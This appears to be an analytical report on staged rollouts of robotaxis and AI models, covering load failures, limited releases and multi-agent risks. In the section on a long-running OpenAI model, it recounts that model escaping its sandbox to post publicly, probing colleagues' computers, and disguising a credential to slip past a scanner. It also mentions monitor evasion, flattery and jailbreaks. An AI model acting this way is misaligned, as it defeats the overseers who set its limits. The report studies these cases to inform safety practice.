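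In its account of a later hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, almost twice the number of Waymo cars in the area. It probably mistook stoppages for vehicles, since Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials at the same hearing cited nearly 1,600 stoppages. The authority's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals does fit Waymo's percentages.

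SFCTA says that in a few of the stoppages, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The surge in requests also made Waymo slower to answer its hotline for emergency workers.

### The backlog as a queue

Waymo has not published how many requests it received, how many people were answering them or how long the cars waited, but a rough calculation can show how such a backlog forms. The 829 cars and the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension come from Waymo, and the other numbers are illustrative.

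Suppose 400 of the cars are in the blackout area at once. Each asks for confirmation after an average of 20 minutes' driving, and remote staff can answer ten such requests a minute. At first the cars send 20 requests a minute, twice what the staff can handle. The backlog then grows more slowly, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If Q cars are waiting, their number changes by

(400 − Q)/20 − 10

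per minute, so it levels off at 200. After 55 minutes, about 190 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait about 19 minutes.

With 100 cars, the staff would receive only five requests a minute. If the staff worked like the single server in the earlier queue formula, cars would get an answer in 12 seconds on average.

| Cars in the area at once | Requests per minute at first | Cars waiting after 55 minutes | Time to an answer |
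|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | about 1 | 12 seconds |
| 400 | 20 | about 190 | about 19 minutes |
| 829 | 41 | about 590 | about an hour |

Four times as many cars therefore wait more than 90 times as long. In this example, outages that affected well under 200 cars would go smoothly, no matter how many there were. This could explain why the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller power cuts.

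A larger fleet waits longer for help only if staffing doesn't keep up. With four times the staff, the 400 cars would wait no longer than the 100 did. But an operator has a good reason not to add staff in proportion. When cars need help for unrelated reasons, their requests average out, so a large fleet needs fewer workers per car to give the same service. If each car requested help once every four hours, 2,000 cars would send only about eight requests a minute. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help at the same time for the same reason, so the averaging no longer helps.

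The cars can also block each other, so an answer doesn't always free a car as it would in a simple queue. On a crowded street, the car that receives the answer may be stuck behind another robotaxi that is still waiting for one. If a third of the answers went to cars that couldn't move and had to ask again, the staff would free only 6.7 cars a minute, and the backlog would level off at about 267 instead of 200. As more cars stood still, more answers would go to cars that couldn't move, which could sustain the overload much as retries do.

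Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could also make delays spiral, though he calls this speculation. The high share of cars that eventually drove on by themselves suggests any such spiral was temporary.

On Waymo's account, the failure during the blackout depended on load and had a shared trigger. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the fault was not in every car. The smaller outages had shown how often a car requests confirmation at a dark signal. Waymo could have multiplied that rate by the size of its current fleet to estimate the number of requests in a large blackout, but this would not have predicted how the cars would block each other.

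Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation. Marking regions is probably better than hiring more staff for the same rare event because it reduces the number of requests, but it applies only to power cuts.

### What Waymo has disclosed about its remote staff

At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer declined to say how many remote workers the company had, Futurism reports. Later that month, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number at about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one worker for about 43 cars. If all 70 had helped only the 829 cars in San Francisco, each would have had about 12.

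These are worldwide figures for February, and the staffing on the night of the blackout remains unknown. At the San Francisco hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars or say when the company would increase its capacity, according to SFCTA.

Waymo has also reported that a signal typically takes a quarter of a second or less to travel each way between a car and a remote worker. That figure doesn't include the wait for a free worker, which is what grew during the blackout.

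### Wuhan, March 2026

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan, according to Chinese media reports cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Police said a systems fault was the likely cause. Baidu had not commented on the cause when the article appeared in April.

A column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a lower count of 80 to 100 cars and a more specific explanation. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers, which triggered a safety procedure that stopped them where they were. The column doesn't attribute this explanation to an official finding. It also reports that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and that neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought effective help.

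The failure is therefore best classified as a shared fault, though the details are unconfirmed. Nothing published so far shows that heavy demand caused it. If the column is right, an engineer could have found the behaviour by disconnecting a single car and watching it stop in the road. But a small trial could not have shown how much harm the cars would do together, because a hundred stopped on the main roads at once can block a large part of a city.

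### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

Seven months after the blackout, Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco again, in the traffic after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars were stuck, one witness counted about 20, and SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number at around a dozen. Some cars stood still for so long that their batteries ran out. Tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic either, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

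Waymo blames extreme congestion and, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, unplanned road closures. Both are plausible, since more than 100,000 people had come to the waterfront. Barmann (2026) reports in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, blamed obstructions by Waymo's cars in a letter about the night.

Some evidence suggests that the robotaxis blocked one another. At one intersection, a line of them waited behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving around it, and human drivers took some time to realise that they had to overtake the whole line, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Many people nearby reported losing mobile phone service, so the cars may also have lost contact with remote staff. Phil Koopman, a specialist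 in driverless-car safety, told ABC7 that a car without communications can't get help, and that even with communications, the few dozen remote assistants couldn't free 100 cars at once.

Congestion clearly contributed, but it isn't known whether the remote staff were overloaded, the cars were cut off, or the cars had nowhere to go, and there is no official finding. Waymo's changes after the blackout probably made little difference, since they deal with dark traffic lights.

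### What regulators have done

China reacted most strongly. Authorities suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan and stopped issuing new permits, according to anonymous sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Without new permits, companies couldn't add cars to their fleets, start trials or expand to new cities. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the halt. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China was authorising robotaxis again by late July. A draft national standard would require a car that loses remote help to handle the situation by itself.

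California's new rules, adopted in April 2026, let the DMV limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it. They also set standards for remote workers and require companies to report cars that become immobilised. Companies must respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and, when officials close an area, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. According to Digital Policy Alert, the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, three days before the gridlock.

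The 30-second limit could test capacity if the DMV enforces it during a large incident. Meeting it on a quiet day shows very little about how a company would perform in a blackout. In one case discussed at the March hearing, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city. Even a prompt order to leave doesn't help a car that has no clear road.

Senator Ed Markey asked federal safety officials to investigate how autonomous-vehicle companies use remote staff (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A July proposal called for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency workers (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

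### Whether a larger fleet should need another permit

San Francisco argues for further permits because the 2023 approval lets Waymo decide how fast to add cars. The city feared that competition would push the company to expand quickly. In July 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to require companies to show through testing that their vehicles can handle large public events. San Diego's public transport operator cited the blackout when it opposed Waymo's latest expansion, fearing that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys.

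The commission's staff approved that expansion in August 2026, after asking Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions and finding its answer responsive. They ruled that San Diego's objection raised either broader policy issues, which belong in a separate proceeding on new rules, or road safety issues, which belong to the DMV.

Waymo argues that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needs to address in that proceeding. It opposes a new 30-day attestation for each expansion, arguing that the original purpose was to give new companies experience on the road, which it already has. It also opposes a fixed response time for passenger support, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars learn to handle more situations alone. Groups representing blind people, cyclists and victims of drunk driving supported the latest expansion, citing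 better access to transport and the prospect of fewer crashes. If robotaxis do crash less than human drivers, slowing their growth leads to more injuries.

Waymo's argument about experience is strong for faults in single cars, because more miles help reveal them. It is much weaker for a backlog like December's, because experience with 100 cars would not have shown what would happen with 400 cars and the same staff. The DMV's power to restrict fleets could limit the damage from such a failure, but it doesn't require a company to show it is ready before adding cars.

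A permit based only on the number of cars would also be crude. A company with 1,000 cars that rarely need help could be safer in a blackout than one with 300 cars that often do. Regulators could instead require a company to test its remote staff against the demand from its planned fleet. Waymo could replay the requests from 20 December to its staff in a simulation, at the speed they originally arrived, and then repeat it with twice as many. No cars would be on the street, so the number of requests could safely rise well beyond what the staff can handle. However, the simulation would leave out the blocked intersections and empty batteries that made the real incidents worse.

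## Limited releases of AI models: how they are run, what they found and what they missed

AI developers mostly decide for themselves who gets a new model first and when to widen access, whereas California's regulators decide where robotaxis may carry passengers. Developers have staged some releases since at least 2019, but the early ones had little in common with today's.

### From four sizes of model to a list of approved users

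OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs, in four sizes. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the smallest came out in February 2019 with 124 million weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion weights, came out nine months after the first.

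OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions of GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. The gaps between releases gave the company time to study one version before publishing the next, and gave the public time to become warier of what they read. OpenAI also worked with four outside research groups, which studied misuse, bias and ways to detect machine-written text.

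One of these groups, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The second-smallest version scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the largest version.

These stages varied what the model could do but did not limit the number of users. Anyone could download a version and run it on their own computer, so heavy use couldn't overload OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI also couldn't withdraw a version that caused problems. OpenAI had to judge whether the next version was safe by extrapolating from smaller models.

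Predicting a larger model's behavior from a smaller one's is reasonable for something like credibility, which rose fairly smoothly with size, but riskier for misuse. OpenAI saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no sign that they were building anything. It also expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more coherently. If a small model writes too badly to be worth misusing, the absence of misuse is weak evidence about a better one. Solaiman and colleagues added that skilled groups, such as government hackers, are hard to observe.

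In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the third version could change its plans for the fourth. By the time the fourth came out, other organisations had released larger models, so holding it back would have protected very little. OpenAI kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

Today OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their leading models on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. "Staged release" now usually means giving a few people access to the whole model before everyone else. The developer can watch how they use it, block some requests and withdraw the model. Users also share the servers, so load matters in a way it didn't for GPT-2.

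### Three releases in 2026

A typical release now starts with internal deployment, moves to selected testers and vetted customers, and ends with general access, often for paying customers first. Developers skip or combine some of these steps, and some models never reach general access.

| Model | First outside users | Main reason for starting small | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | About 50 organisations, from April | Attackers might use it to break into software | About 150 more organisations, from June |
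| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Selected testers and organisations, from September | Attackers might use it, or the model might take unauthorised actions | Paying customers soon afterwards, without its most advanced cybersecurity abilities |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Testers, partners and government users, from late September | Google was still testing it | Paying customers, from mid-October |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

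Anthropic didn't plan to make this version generally available. Before releasing a model this capable to the public, it wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new ones first on a less capable model. This is a sensible way to stage a safeguard, because many ordinary users and some attackers can test it on a model that can do less damage if the safeguard fails.

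In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group added industries such as power, water and health care, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations in the project, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It had therefore chosen them for the importance of what they protect, so they are very unlike a random sample of future users.

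Anthropic later began to release the same model in two forms. Claude Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, and Claude Mythos is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on one test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The gap came from tasks in which the safeguards intervened.

Access has sometimes narrowed. The US government issued an export control directive that suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations, with the government's approval. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, covering its publicly available models as well as Mythos. Mythos 5.2, released later in the autumn, kept the same arrangement and was available only to vetted cybersecurity and life-science users.

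OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that attackers might use GPT-6 Astra, and that the model might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The second danger exists before any outsider has access, so OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also introduced a behaviour test that the model must pass before employees can use it. For other models, internal deployment had been the cautious first step.

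Before the public release, OpenAI strengthened Astra's refusals and added monitors that can stop a task when the model seems to be exceeding its authority. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI first gave Astra's full cybersecurity abilities to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reports that they included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI declined to name. The general version went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports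 that the wait annoyed users and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for it.

Google also widened access to Gemini 4 Argon quickly. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Google gave no date for a general launch when it announced the model. Two weeks later, on 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Free users still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. That article says Google continued testing during the two weeks but mentions no result that Argon had to achieve before access widened.

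A shortage of computing capacity would be another good reason to start small, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave it as one in these announcements. Whatever the reason, starting with paying customers keeps the number of users down and lets the developer watch the load on its servers grow, much as Heathrow could watch queues build up as each airline moved into Terminal 2.

### What vetted users can and cannot test

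The first users of Mythos and Astra were mostly security professionals, who can judge how well a model finds software flaws. Their use is a poor test of whether safeguards stop attackers, because a bank securing its own software, for example, has no reason to spend weeks trying to trick the model into helping it break into someone else's systems.

Vetted users may not have the safeguards that the public will get. Anthropic's tiers for security professionals have fewer automatic blocks, because the usual ones would interrupt legitimate work. Months of trouble-free use by these customers would show that Anthropic had chosen them well, but would provide very little evidence about what happens when millions of unvetted users have the version with the usual blocks.

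Early access to Mythos Preview revealed a load problem outside Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing*, the company used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. People then had to check each suspected flaw, report it and write a repair. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had a repair. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting to be reported.

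Some of the delay was normal, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also thought it was unaware of some repairs. But several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to repair.

The same problem occurs when a canary's failed cache overloads a shared database. Only about 50 organisations had the model, but one of them could produce enough work to overwhelm volunteers everyone depends on. The limited release therefore gave early warning of a bottleneck that would have been much worse if thousands of companies had started scanning the same projects on the same day.

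### Four failures, and what decided when they came to light

The next four cases come mainly from the developers' own accounts. None of the failures strictly depended on load, because each fault could have affected a single user on an otherwise idle system.

| Case | When the developer recognised the problem | What decided this |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's chatbot, 2023 | During a public preview | Length of conversations and mix of users |
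| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | During internal deployment | Length of each task |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | After full release | Choice of metric |
| Anthropic's quality faults, 2025 | After weeks in service | Choice of metric, then a change in routing |

### Long conversations with Bing

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to people on a waiting list. After the first week, the company reported that in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be prompted to answer in a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. In one famous conversation, it told a journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

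Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, then relaxed the limits over the following weeks. It said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It also admitted that it hadn't fully foreseen how many people would chat with a search engine for entertainment.

The preview revealed the problem because it included people who used the chatbot in unexpected ways. The number of users mattered less. Suppose one conversation in 100 is very long, and one in 20 of those goes badly. A random sample would need about 6,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including a bad one. A tester who held only long conversations would need about 60 for the same chance.

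Microsoft could therefore have found this behaviour with a few employees willing to hold long conversations, if it had known to look for it. The preview was useful because users exposed the problem without anyone having to guess it in advance. Microsoft could then easily cap the length of conversations before the chatbot reached the rest of Bing's users.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI found a more worrying problem before any outsider had access. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. After the model passed the usual tests, the company let a limited number of employees use it under monitoring.

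In one task, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model for a public contest. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's rules called for posting them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and posted its results on GitHub.

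Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. A ten-minute test might have shown this model failing to get out too. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of finding a way round its restrictions in each hour of work. It would then escape in about 1% of half-hour tests, but in about 77% of three-day tasks. The real chance probably isn't constant, but the longer tasks gave the model more opportunities to escape.

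In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a password-like code in the model's command. The model then split the code into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran. The stated purpose in its written reasoning was to get past the scanner. Each step looked harmless to a safeguard that checked steps one at a time.

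OpenAI paused access and used these incidents to write new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, because losing them had contributed to the incidents. It also built a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user.

OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to enter other employees' computers without a good reason. The reruns could not reproduce the original events exactly, so a model that behaved well the second time might have done so only because it took a different route.

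OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. This is probably the best evidence in this group that a limited stage can find what earlier tests miss. But the evidence comes from the company itself, and several weeks of use by a small number of users may not reveal rarer failures.

The case also shows that a small stage doesn't always contain the harm. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited the model's method, including one by a rival company's AI model. The post leaked a useful training trick, but if it had leaked a password or a customer's data, pausing the model would not have undone the leak.

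### A flattering update that users liked

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, passed a small trial in April 2025 but failed soon after it was released to all users. The new version agreed with users too readily, praised poor ideas and could encourage people in harmful plans. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that people outside OpenAI identified the flattery and the encouragement of self-harm, and that the company went back to an earlier version.

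OpenAI had compared the update with the old version in an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its routine tests also looked good. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It decided to go ahead because of the good test results, which it later said was the wrong decision.

A larger trial would not have helped if it had measured the same thing. If people tend to slightly prefer the version that praises them, a comparison with a million users will show the same preference as one with 1,000, but with much more certainty. By that measure, the fault was an improvement. OpenAI had also used user ratings to train the update, so the training and the trial were likely to miss the same problems.

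The full release exposed the problem because it let people judge the model in ways that the trial didn't record. Users compared answers, posted the worst ones and complained publicly. Checking a few hundred of the trial's conversations for flattery might well have revealed the problem earlier. As at TSB, the organisation already had a warning. Some experts were uneasy, but a favourable test result was easier to act on.

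### Misrouted requests at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. The company eventually traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in how it ran the models. A change in how load was handled enlarged one of these faults, which already existed.

Anthropic was preparing some servers for extremely long inputs. From 5 August, its routing system mistakenly sent them some ordinary requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the answers were worse. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

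The other two kinds of fault corrupted some answers, for example by inserting Thai or Chinese characters into English text or making the model pick unlikely words. Anthropic said it never lowers a model's quality because of high demand, and by its account the servers weren't overloaded. A misrouted request would have been handled just as badly when traffic was low.

A fault of this size can go unnoticed in an average. Suppose users complain about 2% of normal answers and 10% of answers from the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises from 2% to only 2.06%, a change no engineer would notice. With 16% misrouted, it reaches 3.3%. Comparing complaint rates by type of server would have shown the fivefold difference from the first day, just as Google's engineers find a bad canary by comparing error rates by version.

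The share of requests also understated how many people were affected. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Programmers send many messages, so even a small chance of misrouting per message can affect many of them. The routing also tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got one bad answer after another while others got none. An engineer who tried to reproduce a complaint could easily see no bad answers.

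Anthropic normally tries changes on a small canary group first and also runs standard quality tests. Those tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake before the end of a task. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about. The company concluded that it had relied too much on noisy tests, and planned more sensitive ones that would run continuously on the live service.

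A longer canary might not have caught Anthropic's routing fault, since the share of misrouted requests stayed small for more than three weeks, until a separate change made it jump. The fault in Google Cloud's quota checks also looked harmless until a later event made it serious. But unlike Google Cloud's, Anthropic's fault was already doing some damage in the early weeks, so better measurement could have found it.

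### Whether staging adds anything

One can reasonably argue that limited releases add little. Most new models are only slightly more capable than models people can already use, so releasing one to everybody at once is a small change. If a developer's own tests reveal a model's dangerous abilities, its safeguards resist attack and its monitoring catches misuse, then a few weeks of limited access should reveal nothing new. The developer would do better to work on the tests, safeguards and monitoring.

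The GPT-4o case partly supports this view, because a test for flattery would have caught the problem without exposing any users to it. A few dozen long test conversations would probably have done the same for Bing.

But developers can't write a test for a problem they haven't thought of. OpenAI wrote its tests for long tasks after the incidents, and those tests were useful because they were based on real use. A limited stage can therefore give developers ideas for the next model's tests, even if they find fewer and fewer problems during that stage as the tests improve.

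The other conditions don't hold yet either. In May 2026, and again in June, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instruct it to, and that its written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour. This makes monitoring alone a weaker reason to skip the early stages, though it doesn't mean that Astra is more dangerous overall, because Astra was also less likely to break safety rules.

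Mythos Preview was much better at finding security flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. When a new model is that much better, a few months' head start is valuable to defenders even if the limited release reveals nothing about the model.

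Delaying wider release also gives defenders time to repair software, which is a separate benefit from testing. This benefit is temporary, as Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The backlog of unrepaired flaws shows that some defenders can't repair flaws as fast as the model finds them.

Limiting access to a model postpones misuse better than it measures the risk of it. At Astra's refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would get past the model's refusals at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, so this is not an estimate of the actual risk. But it suggests that a trial with a handful of attackers could look reassuring even if thousands of attackers sharing their successes would soon get through. Paying skilled people to attack the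 public version, as OpenAI and others do, tests whether attackers can get through more directly than giving vetted customers early access.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to adopt suitable safety measures, and includes staged access among its many examples. A developer might start with vetted users, widen access based on what its monitoring shows, or withhold a model's weights at first. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign decide the size and length of each stage.

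*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary guidance from a US university centre. It recommends staged release alongside independent audits and adversarial testing. It also lists incremental scale-up and gives high priority to deciding, at each major stage of development, whether to proceed.

A company could follow all this advice and still learn little from its limited release. It could give a model to 50 friendly customers for two weeks, receive no complaints and widen access. Stricter rules would require companies to state what each stage is supposed to reveal and what result would stop the next one. Among the 2026 releases, OpenAI's test before internal use comes closest to this standard, because a bad result blocks the next step.

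### Weights that nobody can recall

In every case so far where a developer repaired or withdrew a model, it could do so because it ran the model itself. A developer loses that option once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o, which OpenAI could replace for all its users, with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights the company published. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from one website. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would still work.

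Publishing weights also removes the protections around a model. Users can switch off the filters that check its inputs and outputs, and nobody can monitor what they do with it. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, sometimes within minutes and for tens of dollars.

A limited stage is more valuable before an open release than before a hosted one because it is the developer's last chance to change course. The developer can also lose control of it more easily. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release began, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

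Few developers of open models describe a staged deployment. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for 16 widely used or frequently misused models and found no mention of one. Stable Diffusion was among the 16 and did have a staged release, so an omission from a technical report doesn't prove that the developer skipped the step. But outsiders can't learn from findings that the developer leaves out.

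Some technical methods would let people use part of a model before its full release. A developer could keep some of the model on its own servers and put the rest on users' computers, but this slows the model down, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part. The developer could instead tie the model to particular secure hardware, which many users don't have. It could also encrypt the model, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, fewer than the smallest GPT-2 has.

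In an ordinary hosted trial, the developer's filters stay on and users can't alter the model, so the trial tests a safer product than the one the developer is about to publish. Letting outsiders fine-tune the model on the developer's servers would be more realistic. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer doing this would usually not want to restrict the training examples people submit, because the aim is to see how they would misuse the model once they had the weights.

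## Many AI agents running at once

Internal deployment involves relatively few people, but it can still run many copies of the model at once. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

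Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, object that developers test today's AI systems in isolation even though these systems will soon interact. If this objection is right, even a thorough test of one agent could miss failures that occur only with several agents.

### What a test of one agent leaves out

Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two agents edit the same file and overwrite each other's changes. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two firms' agents keep outbidding each other for one delivery slot. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when rival shops' agents keep prices high. All three can be coordination failures,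 like robotaxis blocking one another, because each agent may work correctly on its own.

Agents can also fail together because they use the same resources. The code-sharing site GitHub handled roughly a billion commits (saved changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was handling 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. Anthropic's programming tool made only 4.5% of the public commits, so no single product explains the growth. Testing one agent as it saved its work would not have shown that GitHub might run short of capacity.

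Copies of one model may make the same mistake at the same moment. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents each have a 5% chance of misreading prices on a given day. If their errors are independent, about 50 agents misread prices each day, and rarely more than 64. If the errors all come from the same changes to a popular website, all 1,000 agents misread prices on one day in 20 and none do on the other days. A test of one agent would show a 5% error rate in both cases.

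Messages between agents can spread a mistake further. Suppose an agent that holds a false belief has a 2% chance of convincing each of the others. Among ten agents, it convinces 0.18 others on average, and the mistake dies out. Among 400, it convinces about eight, and each of those can convince more. The average rises above one at around 50 agents, so a test with ten would miss the problem. This assumes that every agent can reach every other. If each agent hears from only nine others, the average stays at 0.18 at any population size.

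Some failures may become less likely as the number of agents grows. A test with one seller can't reveal collusion, but two sellers may find it easier to keep prices high than 200 would, because each extra seller might undercut the rest. A trial with a few agents could therefore overstate some dangers and miss others.

### Experiments with more than one agent

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which agents acted for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, messaged some of the businesses it found, received offers and paid for one. The researchers tested two market sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses. They ran each experiment five times.

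The market's score was the sum of the customers' gains. A purchase had value only if it included everything the customer had asked for. For example, a customer who valued a meal at $20 and paid $10 gained $10, but one who paid $10 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating she wanted lost $10. When the search tool returned the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest possible score.

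The paper's abstract reports that performance "degrades sharply with scale", where "scale" means the number of search results. In the larger market, raising this number from 3 to 100 while keeping the number of agents the same reduced the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A market with more businesses would probably return more results, so growth could cause this problem indirectly, but the experiment doesn't show that a larger population of agents fails more often. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

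Customers' agents also chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. The researchers estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A small test with three offers can reveal this bias, but the damage to a whole market could be much greater than such a test would suggest, because companies would gain more from answering quickly than from lowering their prices. The simulated businesses couldn't start competing on speed in this way because they didn't learn from earlier sales.

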